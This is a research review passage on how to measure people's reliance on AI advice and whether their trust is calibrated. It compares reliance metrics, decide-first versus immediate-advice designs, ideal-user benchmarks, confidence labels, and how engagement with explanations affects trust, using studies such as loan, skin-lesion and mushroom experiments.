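The fraction is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. A person who goes from 59% to 62% after advice of 60% gets a weight of 3, and a few such cases can dominate an average. Researchers should decide in advance how to handle these cases. They should also show the distribution of weights, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the participants adopted it and half ignored it.

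### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review by the researchers' view of appropriate reliance. Ten take the traditional view that people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which covers only cases where just one of the person's first answer and the advice is right. Two take the dominance view, which concerns whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

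With a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, each right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns. The three views label them differently:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Officer's cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
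| wrong | right | wrong | 2 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 4 | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 1 | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
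| right | right | right | 8 | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |

The traditional view is based on the final decision, which is what matters to a loan applicant, whoever made the mistake first. It's also the only one of the three views that works without a first answer. However, it gives people credit or blame for things the advice didn't cause. The appropriateness view removes most of that problem but discards more than half of the officer's cases.

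Researchers who take the dominance view look at changes of mind. Campagner and colleagues, for example, divide the number of changes by the number of recommendations, which gives 6/20 for the officer. They then subtract harmful changes from helpful ones and divide by all changes, which gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The positive score correctly indicates that the AI did her more good than harm, even though she couldn't tell when to follow its advice. The labels can also be confusing, because "beneficial over-reliance" means switching to correct advice, which most people would call reliance.

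Researchers can publish before this argument is settled. If they report how many cases fell into each of the eight patterns, separately for each participant and explanation, readers can calculate any of the measures for yes-or-no answers.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

A two-step design is the obvious way to get a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used one. But making people commit to an answer before seeing the advice may change how they treat it, and many systems outside the laboratory show their advice immediately.

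Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested the difference directly. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about 4 of the students. Participants worked in a one-step or a two-step design, and saw the AI's prediction either alone or with the three facts that best supported it. They weren't told how many answers they had got right until the end.

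The odds of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step design as in the one-step design (p = 0.001), while overall agreement was only slightly higher (p = 0.06). Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance or overall agreement.

Reported trust, on a five-point scale, showed a different pattern:

| Design | Without explanations | With explanations |
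|---|---|---|
| One-step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with higher trust only in the two-step design. The interaction between design and explanation was significant (p < 0.01), but the differences within each design were small. Based on the published means and standard deviations, trust in the two-step design was 0.14 points higher with explanations (95% interval about −0.05 to 0.33). The study is therefore decent evidence that the effect of an explanation depends on the design, but weaker evidence that explanations raise trust in either design.

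The result on over-reliance conflicts with a well-known earlier experiment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers tried three designs meant to make people think, in which people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. They compared these with two designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately.

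When the AI was wrong, people in the three thinking designs chose the AI's ingredient in 48% of cases, compared with 64% in the other two designs (p = 0.003). For the complete decision, which also included choosing a replacement, the figures were 26% and 30%, and the difference wasn't significant.

The 48% pools three designs, only one of which had people decide first, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three. That is weak support for any one design in particular, though the result is often taken as evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, and Spillner and colleagues describe it that way. The tasks also differ in how many wrong answers are possible, which affects the measure. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong automatically agrees with it. With about ten ingredients to choose from, a person can be wrong without matching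 the AI, so fewer of people's own mistakes count as over-reliance.

Spillner and colleagues' experiment is the better test of deciding first, because that was the only difference between the designs. But all its evidence on over-reliance comes from the same four students, participants gained or lost nothing by their decisions, and the researchers picked the AI's mistakes at random, so there was no pattern to discover. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a student were more open to the AI's view. Perhaps being asked the same question twice also made some of them suspect their first answer was wrong.

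Other results don't settle how deciding before seeing the AI's advice affects reliance. Spillner and colleagues cite one experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they decided first, and another in which deciding first improved performance. It is probably best to assume that the effect depends on the task, and to test an explanation in the same setup in which people will use it.

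A researcher who needs a one-step design can still learn something about the AI's influence by adding a group that works without it. Buçinca and colleagues did this. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% in the thinking designs and 8% in the other two. Comparing the groups shows how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy on average, but not which people changed their minds. A researcher who needs each person's first answers can collect them for all the cases before showing any advice, then have people repeat the cases with advice. This takes longer, and people may remember their first answers.

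Spillner and colleagues also compared people's reported trust with their decisions. Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with the agreement rate (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35) and at 0.25 with the switch rate (0.09 to 0.39). These correlations probably understate the connection. The published rates imply that each person initially disagreed with the system only about six times, which is too few to measure an individual's switch rate precisely.

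*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.425, between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and how often they followed the AI's recommendations. The questionnaire covered intentions as well as beliefs, which may explain the higher correlation. Even so, the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. People who trusted the AI less tended to look more at the underlying evidence. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

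In a third design, people can hand over a decision to the AI without seeing its advice. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous after a short training phase with explanations. For each of 20 new mushrooms, participants could decide themselves or delegate to an AI that they knew might make mistakes. A right answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other.

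Participants delegated 35% of the decisions. They were wrong in 44.8% of the decisions they made themselves, while the AI was wrong in about 20% of those they delegated. With the 25-point penalty, delegating earned about 7 points per mushroom and deciding alone lost about 3, so most people relied on the AI much less than they should have. Neither the size of the penalty nor a more interactive explanation significantly changed how often participants delegated, but participants reported more trust in the AI at the end.

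Abbaspour Onari and colleagues consider delegation a stricter test of trust than following advice, because people who delegate give up control without knowing what the AI will say. Delegation is a good test of confidence in a system as a whole, but it is less useful for studying explanations of particular verdicts, since people never see the verdict they are relying on.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

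The officer scored 13/20 and the AI alone would have scored 14/20, which suggests she should have followed it more. But she also accepted 5 of its 6 mistakes, which suggests the opposite. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that such contradictions arise because the usual measures mix two problems: following the AI too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases.

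Their solution is to compare the person with an ideal user, who sees the same case, the same first answer and the same advice, and draws the best possible conclusion about which answer to pick. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. For the officer this is 6/9, the same as her switch rate. They then calculate four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer. For the officer it is 14/20.
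- The benchmark is the ideal user's score. If the ideal user can always tell who is right in a disagreement, it is 17/20, because the 3 shared mistakes remain.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person, but can choose which ones.
- The actual score is the real person's, here 13/20.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, the score people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score is the discrimination loss, the score they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining person and AI could add.

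The ideal user would follow the AI in 6 of the 9 disagreements, as many as the officer did. The constrained benchmark is therefore also 17/20, and she has no reliance loss. Her discrimination loss is 4 decisions, or 4/3 of the possible gain. A colleague who followed all the advice would have a reliance loss of 3 decisions and no discrimination loss. The colleague needs to follow the AI less, but telling the officer to trust it more or less would not address her loss.

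This approach has the advantage of weighting errors by the harm they do. If approving a bad loan does five times as much harm as refusing a good one, the researcher can build that into the scores. If the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, choosing the worse one does little harm on average, so it has little effect on the measurement.

The diagnosis depends on how much the ideal user is assumed to know, which is difficult to decide. Suppose that nothing in the applications indicates which of the 9 disagreements the AI got right. The AI is right in 6 of them, so the best policy is to follow it every time, which scores 14/20. An ideal user who could follow it in only 6 of the 9 would have to choose those 6 at random and would score 13/20 on average, the same as the officer. She now has no discrimination loss and a reliance loss of one decision, which is the opposite of the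 earlier diagnosis from the same 20 decisions.

Guo and colleagues recognize this problem and calculate two versions of the benchmark. The upper one assumes that the ideal user can know the outcome of every case. The lower one groups similar cases and assumes that the ideal user knows only how often each answer is right within a group. Their main results use the upper version, and they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions. Anyone using the method should show both.

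The framework also assumes that explanations give the ideal user no new information, because they derive from the case and the advice, which the ideal user already understands perfectly. An explanation can then help only by bringing real people closer to the benchmark. This assumption suits a bar chart of loan factors, but not a chatbot's explanation that links to an outside source, because the source can contain new information about the right answer and so raise the benchmark.

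Campagner and colleagues object that the framework captures whether people adopt right advice but not whether they reject wrong advice. This is true of the reliance level alone, which measures only how often a person follows the AI. But they overlook the discrimination loss, which increases whenever someone follows wrong advice instead of right advice.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and came to different conclusions about what had gone wrong. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from considering the participants' own answers. With nearly every kind of explanation, participants would have done better by always following the AI. Researchers can check for this in a pilot study and choose another task if people have nothing to add.

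The second study, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, for instance by giving its past accuracy on similar cases, instead of trying to adjust people's overall trust.

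In the third study, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and compared one-step and two-step designs. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two. The form of the answer mattered more in the reanalysis. People came closer to the ideal user when they gave a probability than when they had to say yes or no.

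## Comparing trust with how good the system is

To tell whether a rise in trust was justified, researchers need to decide how much trust the system deserved, but many skip this step. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, screened more than 1,000 papers on calibrating trust and kept 96. They excluded any study that compared trust with and without an explanation but never related that trust to what the system could do. Only two medical papers were kept. Many of the others had tried to increase trust regardless of how good the system was.

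### What the right amount of trust could be

Suppose a phone app labels skin lesions as melanoma or harmless, and its makers advertise an accuracy of 85%. A user checks 20 lesions, 5 of which are melanomas. The app flags 3 of the melanomas and misses 2, and it also flags 3 harmless lesions, so it labels 15 of the 20 correctly. The user rates her trust in the app at 70 out of 100.

| Benchmark | Value | Verdict on a trust rating of 70 |
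|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stated to the user | 85% | 15 points too low |
| Accuracy in the cases she saw | 15/20 = 75% | 5 points too low |
| Recall (share of melanomas that the app flags) | 3/5 = 60% | 10 points too high |
| Precision (share of flagged lesions that are melanomas) | 3/6 = 50% | 20 points too high |
| Correctness of the single case | 100% or 0% | 30 points too low in 15 cases, 70 too high in 5 |

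Stated accuracy is a reasonable benchmark for trust when users have little other information about the system, but people sometimes misread the figure. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants trusted a deception detector more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency.

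The accuracy people experience matters more once they have used the system. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites an experiment in which a high stated accuracy raised trust, but less so after participants saw the system do worse than stated. But a session contains few cases. If a system gets 12 of 15 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%, so a sensible participant who had also read a stated accuracy wouldn't just settle on the observed 80%.

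People can also misjudge the accuracy they experienced. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people give feedback to a system that detected objects in images and to one that classified texts. Participants thought the image system became less accurate over the session and the text system more accurate, although neither changed. Researchers should therefore calculate experienced accuracy from the cases participants saw, and ask participants for their estimate separately. If someone's trust fits their estimate but not the calculated accuracy, the explanation needs to help them notice mistakes.

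The choice between precision and recall depends on the decision the user is making. Precision matters to a user who has just received a melanoma warning, while recall matters to a user who wants to know whether the app would catch a melanoma if she had one. Overall accuracy can be high even when both are low, because most lesions are harmless and the app gets most of those right.

RAIR and RSR are based on whether the AI is correct in each case. They work well for decisions, but this benchmark is too strict for a single trust rating. If someone knows that the app is correct on 75% of lesions like this one and rates her trust at 75, her rating is off by 25 points when the app is right and 75 when it is wrong.

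How much people should rely on an AI also depends on their own ability. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) argue in *Who Should I Trust* that people should weigh the AI's chance of being right on a case against their own. Suppose the app is right 75% of the time, the user is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the app is right two thirds of the time (0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, against 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15). A dermatologist who is right 90% of the time should side with the app in far fewer disagreements, since it is right in only a quarter of them. In an experiment with 293 people, Ma and colleagues' methods for taking both chances into account led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone.

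Some decisions have no benchmark. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* gives the example of a hiker who asks an AI which path to take in a storm. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. Researchers can check which path is shorter, but which path is best depends on goals that the hiker may still be working out, perhaps under the AI's influence. A study can measure calibration only for the part of the question that can be checked.

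### Distance and sensitivity

Even with an agreed benchmark, there are two ways to compare trust with it. Distance is how far trust is from the benchmark. Sensitivity is how much trust changes when the system's quality changes. In this invented example, an explanation improves one and does nothing for the other:

| | 90%-accurate system | 65%-accurate system | Gap in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust without explanation | 60 | 55 | 5 |
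| Trust with explanation | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Distance without explanation | 30 | 10 | |
| Distance with explanation | 15 | 5 | |

The explanation raised trust by 15 points for both systems, so the gap in trust is still 5 points, although the systems differ by 25 points in accuracy. This increase halved the distance between trust and accuracy for each system, but a change unrelated to accuracy, such as a more attractive logo, might have done the same.

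The improvement in distance also depends on which systems the researchers tested. If a third system were 50% accurate and people's trust in it rose from 50 to 65, its distance would grow from 0 to 15. Because the distances are unsigned, they also don't show that people went from trusting the 65%-accurate system too little to trusting it too much.

Sensitivity can mislead as well. If another explanation took trust to 55 in the better system and 30 in the worse one, the gap would match the 25-point difference in accuracy, but trust in both systems would be 35 points too low. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) measured how far users' trust follows changes in reliability, which they call trust sensitivity. As Wischnewski and colleagues note, Merritt's team also warned that highly sensitive people may overreact to changes.

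This distinction is old, but its names vary. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is the degree to which trust responds to changes in capability. Forecasters use "calibration" for whether stated probabilities match outcomes, and "discrimination" or "resolution" for whether they separate right predictions from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that developers can often repair an AI's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence scores. Something similar probably holds for people. It is easy to tell them to trust every system 15 points more, but that won't help them identify the better system.

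Most studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey only check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. If they do, their trust is somewhat sensitive to reliability, but they may still trust both systems too much or too little.

### A trust rating is not a percentage

Subtracting 90% accuracy from a trust rating of 75 assumes that the two numbers are on the same scale. Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right, while a trust rating is a position on a line whose ends might be labelled "not at all" and "completely". A person who gives a rating of 75 may not expect the system to be right 75% of the time. The scales also have different zero points. A system that is 50% accurate at yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin flip and arguably deserves no trust, but the subtraction would treat a trust rating of 50 as correct. The right amount of trust also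 depends on the stakes, since 90% accuracy may be plenty for film recommendations and far too low for an autopilot.

Comparing a questionnaire score with a system's accuracy requires converting the score to a percentage, and the choice of conversion is arbitrary. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion study, the final trust questionnaire averaged 3.89 on a five-point scale. Counting the lowest answer as zero makes that 72%, while dividing by five makes it 78%. For a system that is 75% accurate, the first conversion indicates too little trust and the second too much.

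*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that compares users' trust with its own trustworthiness while they use it. It calculates a trust score from users' ratings and whether they adopt its answers. Its trustworthiness score starts from general benchmark results and changes when an observer records something good or bad. If the difference between the scores exceeds a threshold, the chatbot intervenes. After fifteen sessions, the researchers concluded that the system should judge calibration from the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two estimated scores.

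One solution is to ask a question whose answer is a percentage, such as "How many of 100 cases like this would the system get right?" The subtraction is then legitimate, but the question measures only beliefs about accuracy, which are one part of trust. Another solution is to rely more on sensitivity. If everyone's ratings are 10 points too high because of how they read the scale, the distances are wrong but the gaps between systems are unaffected. This still requires a 5-point difference to mean about the same everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful near the top, where ratings have no room to rise.

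### Five introductions and five sets of cases

Ventura and colleagues' study (May 2026) shows how much these choices matter. The 418 participants, a representative British sample, each judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw the image, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. Participants in the top 10% for estimating the AI's accuracy earned a bonus.

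The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five introductions. One had no example predictions, one had examples where the AI was confident, one had examples where it was unconfident, and one had both kinds. The fifth had both kinds and also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output. Each participant also received one of five packages of cases, in which the AI's accuracy varied.

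The three ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.93 for trust and trustworthiness, 0.87 for trust and estimated accuracy, and 0.91 for trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. People may base their trust in a single prediction on how accurate they think it is. But they may also have given similar answers because they saw three similar sliders in a row, so these ratings don't show whether the attitudes are distinct.

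To measure calibration, the researchers calculated how far participants' ratings were from six benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy and the accuracy, precision and recall in each package. This table shows the share of the variation explained by the packages and introductions. The figures for distance are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Measure | Packages, raw ratings | Packages, distance | Added by introductions, distance |
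|---|---|---|---|
| Final trust questionnaire | 0.2% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Trust in each case | 6.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 33.1% | 3.1% |

The table is weak evidence for Ventura and colleagues' inference that participants noticed how good the predictions in their package were. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, and the AI were 50% accurate in one package and 80% in another, the distances between trust and accuracy would be 20 and 10. The package would then account for all the variation in distance, even though nobody had noticed how good the predictions were. The raw ratings are a better test, and the packages accounted for less than 7% of the variation in those.

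Surprisingly, people who saw the introduction that revealed the AI's weaknesses rated their trust in the predictions at 73 on average, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. The two groups' calibration, measured as distance from a benchmark, differed significantly for three of the six benchmarks when the researchers used trust ratings and for four when they used accuracy estimates.

Calibration showed no sign of improving with experience. Trust fell slightly over the 15 cases, but the decline was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. The researchers couldn't get a reliable model of how distance changed over time. Participants also never saw the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which trust rose over time in systems that were at least 70% accurate and fell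 in less accurate ones.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

Researchers can measure both distance and sensitivity from case to case within a single system. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The shared-scale problem doesn't arise because participants gave probabilities.

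The researchers measured distance with expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into bins by participants' confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. They measured sensitivity with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Someone who gives 90% to every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but an AUC of only 0.5. AUC uses only the order of the ratings, so researchers can also calculate it from ordinary trust ratings.

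The models' internal confidence, which participants didn't see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of participants who read the models' usual explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. These participants also had larger calibration errors than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A participant whose confidence matched the models' accuracy on more typical questions would look overconfident here.

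A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. This matches the invented example, in which trust rises regardless of quality.

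Calibration error and AUC both improved when the researchers analysed only the responses whose wording, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's internal confidence. This was a simulation, since no group of participants used a system that worded its answers this way. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

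### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Confidence labels help only if they are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time, and could then change their answer. The AI's confidence was well calibrated in 8 puzzles (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), the reverse in 7, and medium in 5.

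Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was well calibrated (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points where it was badly calibrated (0 to 4). The rate of appropriate reliance was 0.47 with well-calibrated confidence and 0.25 with badly calibrated confidence. Low confidence in correct advice was particularly harmful. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the odds of rejecting the advice rather than accepting it were 0.54 with well-calibrated confidence and 6.29 with badly calibrated confidence.

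These results show that people follow confidence labels, but not that they can tell good labels from bad ones, because anyone who simply follows the labels will do better where the labels are right than where they are wrong. Participants did rate the advice as slightly more useful when its confidence was well calibrated (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), but their ratings differed much more between high-confidence and low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87). Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same kind of label on each, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the puzzles.

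Each participant saw both reliable and unreliable confidence labels. The high and low labels matched whether the AI was right in only 8 of 15 cases, so participants had little reason to learn to trust them. To find out how an AI with consistently reliable labels would affect people, researchers would have to give one group reliable labels and another group unreliable ones on the same puzzles.

### The minimum design for a claim about calibration

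To claim that an explanation improved calibration, researchers have to vary the quality of what people are trusting, either between systems or between cases.

In a study that varies systems, some people use a better system and some a worse one, each with or without explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied both the accuracy of a classifier and how faithfully the explanations reflected its workings. Accuracy affected trust more, with trust measured by how far people moved towards the classifier's answers. The main result of such a study is how much explanations change the gap between trust in the better system and trust in the worse one. In the invented example, the gap is 75 − 70 = 5 with explanations and 60 − 55 = 5 without them, so the change is zero. Statisticians call this change an interaction, and detecting one takes considerably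 more data than detecting a general rise in trust.

The explanations have to come from the system that people are using. If researchers handicap a model but keep the original model's explanations, participants can't learn about the handicap from them.

Varying the cases takes less work than varying the system, because researchers need only one system that makes some mistakes. The calculation is the same, except that it compares right and wrong advice instead of better and worse systems. For example, in Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was about 7 percentage points without explanations and about 21 with arguments for and against each answer.

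The two designs support different claims. A hospital choosing between products needs staff whose trust reflects the quality of the whole system, while a doctor who already has the product needs to know which recommendations to doubt. An explanation might help with only one of these, so researchers should say which kind of quality they varied. If they varied neither, they can report that trust moved closer to a benchmark they chose in advance, but not that people became better at judging how much trust the system deserves.

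## Telling trust apart from engagement

An explanation informs people about an AI system, but it also gives them something to read, click on or talk to, which can change how they feel about the system whatever the explanation contains. Engagement is how much attention, time, interaction and thought people give to the system and its explanations. Researchers need to know how much of a rise in trust comes from engagement and how much from what people learned.

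### Four measures of engagement

Time is the easiest measure of engagement to record, but a long session may mean that someone was reading carefully, confused or interrupted by a phone call. In the loan study by He and colleagues, people who used the assistant built on a language model probably spent part of their 62 minutes waiting, because the assistant made about 13 calls to the model for each applicant.

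Clicks and queries show what people opened, but not whether they read it. The 61 people in the language-model group sent 1,946 queries, or about three per applicant. Everyone with a chat interface had to view at least two kinds of explanation per applicant, and they learned of this rule only if they tried to move on sooner. They may have opened those two more to comply than out of interest. About 40% of the queries came from ready-made questions on the screen, and some of the others were greetings and thanks.

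The layout affects clicks too. In He and colleagues' two menu-driven chats, which offered explanations in a fixed order, people opened one kind of chart about 14 times on average. In the language-model group, where the order of the suggested questions varied, they opened it 3.6 times. Links to outside pages get few clicks. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the source documents in the same window as the AI's answer, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they judged.

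Researchers usually measure self-reported engagement with the User Engagement Scale. Its short form, which O'Brien, Cairns and Hall published in 2018, has 12 items on focused attention, ease of use, visual appeal and how rewarding the experience was. Researchers often average all 12 items, as He and colleagues did, so an attractive screen can raise the engagement score even if users pay no more attention.

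Depth of thought matters most for an explanation study and is the hardest to measure. A study by He and colleagues compared the three facts people picked as most important with the AI's own ranking. The language-model group spent the most time, but its picks matched the ranking significantly worse than those of the other groups with explanations. This comparison is a useful check on the other measures, but people could score well by copying the top three facts from a chart. A stricter test would be to have them predict the AI's verdict on a new applicant. Even that would measure what people learned rather than how deeply they thought, because someone can think hard about a bad explanation and learn nothing.

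### How engagement can change trust ratings

The simplest route is enjoyment, which can spread to every rating through the halo effect.

Engagement can also give people a sense of control. Someone who can change an applicant's income and watch the system's decision change may feel in charge of the system, and so more comfortable relying on it. There is less evidence that engagement increases trust in this way. In the mushroom study by Abbaspour Onari and colleagues, a more interactive explanation didn't significantly change how often people handed decisions to the AI.

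A third route is the feeling of having understood. People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." A fluent explanation could strengthen this illusion, leading people to trust a system because they wrongly believe they understand how it works.

Finally, people who engage with an explanation may actually check the system, which can raise or lower their trust. In a study of meal choices, the AI's questions kept referring to pizza on a plate that had none, and one participant wrote that the mistake made them want to pick the other meal.

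A trust score alone doesn't show why people trust a system. In the 2025 study *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, participants worked with a system that searches for good settings in few trials. They rated it in a baseline phase and again with explanations in the form of rules, pictures or text. Total trust scores rose significantly with all three formats. Ratings of familiarity and of people's general propensity to trust also rose overall, though neither should depend much on the content of explanations about this particular system. Some of the rise in trust may therefore have come from practice or general goodwill.

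### More time and agreement, but no clear gain in accuracy

He and colleagues expected a conversation to engage people more than a dashboard would, and so improve their understanding, trust and reliance. They compared five groups. The first saw only the AI's verdict, and the second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation behind tabs. The third could get the same explanations from a menu-driven chat, and the fourth used a version of that chat that referred back to the three facts the participant had picked. The fifth could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4.

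| Group | Minutes | Self-reported engagement (1–5) | Agreement rate | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 22 | 3.15 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 34 | 3.33 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Menu-driven chat | 52 | 3.20 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Chat about own reasons | 45 | 3.28 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Language-model chat | 62 | 3.44 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

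The groups differed significantly in session length but not in self-reported engagement. The largest gap in engagement, between the first and last groups, was 0.29 points. Taken alone, that gap has a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.54, but this overstates the certainty because the gap is the largest of ten possible comparisons. The study doesn't rule out a real difference in how involved people felt, but it does show that session length can nearly triple with little change in the questionnaire score, so researchers can't use one as a substitute for the other.

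The trust ratings came from three parts of Körber's questionnaire: understanding and predictability, the system's reliability, and trust itself. Only the first differed significantly between groups, with higher scores for the dashboard and the two menu-driven chats than for the verdict alone. That part measures understanding more than trust, but He and colleagues count the result as partial support for their prediction about trust.

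People's behaviour changed much more. All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group without them. They also kept far fewer of their own right answers when the AI was wrong: RSR was 0.57 without explanations and between 0.11 and 0.29 with them. RAIR, the rate of switching to right advice, was higher in every explanation group than with the verdict alone, but the difference was significant only for the menu-driven chat. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so accuracy didn't improve significantly. In the language-model group, people switched to the AI's answer in about 48% of the cases where that corrected a mistake and about 89% of the cases where it introduced one. The second figure is rough because the AI was wrong about only three applicants, which gave each person at most three chances to be misled.

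Extra time alone doesn't seem to explain the extra reliance. Most of the increase in agreement seems to come with having any explanation at all. The dashboard group spent 12 more minutes than the verdict-only group, and its agreement was 12 percentage points higher. The language-model chat group spent another 28 minutes, but its agreement was only 3 points higher than the dashboard group's. RSR did fall further, from 0.29 with the dashboard to 0.11 with the language model, a significant difference. But He and colleagues recruited the language-model group later, as a follow-up, so this comparison lacks the random assignment that the others have.

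He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, and their correlations fit this idea. People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the important facts agreed with the AI more (0.25) and kept fewer of their own right answers (−0.29), but were hardly more accurate (0.05). People whose choice of facts matched the AI's ranking were more accurate (0.33), but they also kept fewer of their own right answers (−0.30), so actually knowing which facts the AI ranks highest doesn't protect people from its mistakes either. However, the researchers did not test the illusion directly, for instance by having participants explain the system's reasoning and then rate their understanding again.

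### When trust questions double as engagement questions

The pizza example comes from Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*. They asked 108 people which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants decided alone, saw the AI's choice and decided again, then received one of six kinds of support and decided a third time. The support was a written explanation, labelled pictures of the food, confidence levels for the AI and the participant, a request to enter confidence levels, questions written by the AI, or a chart of past performance. Eighteen people received each kind.

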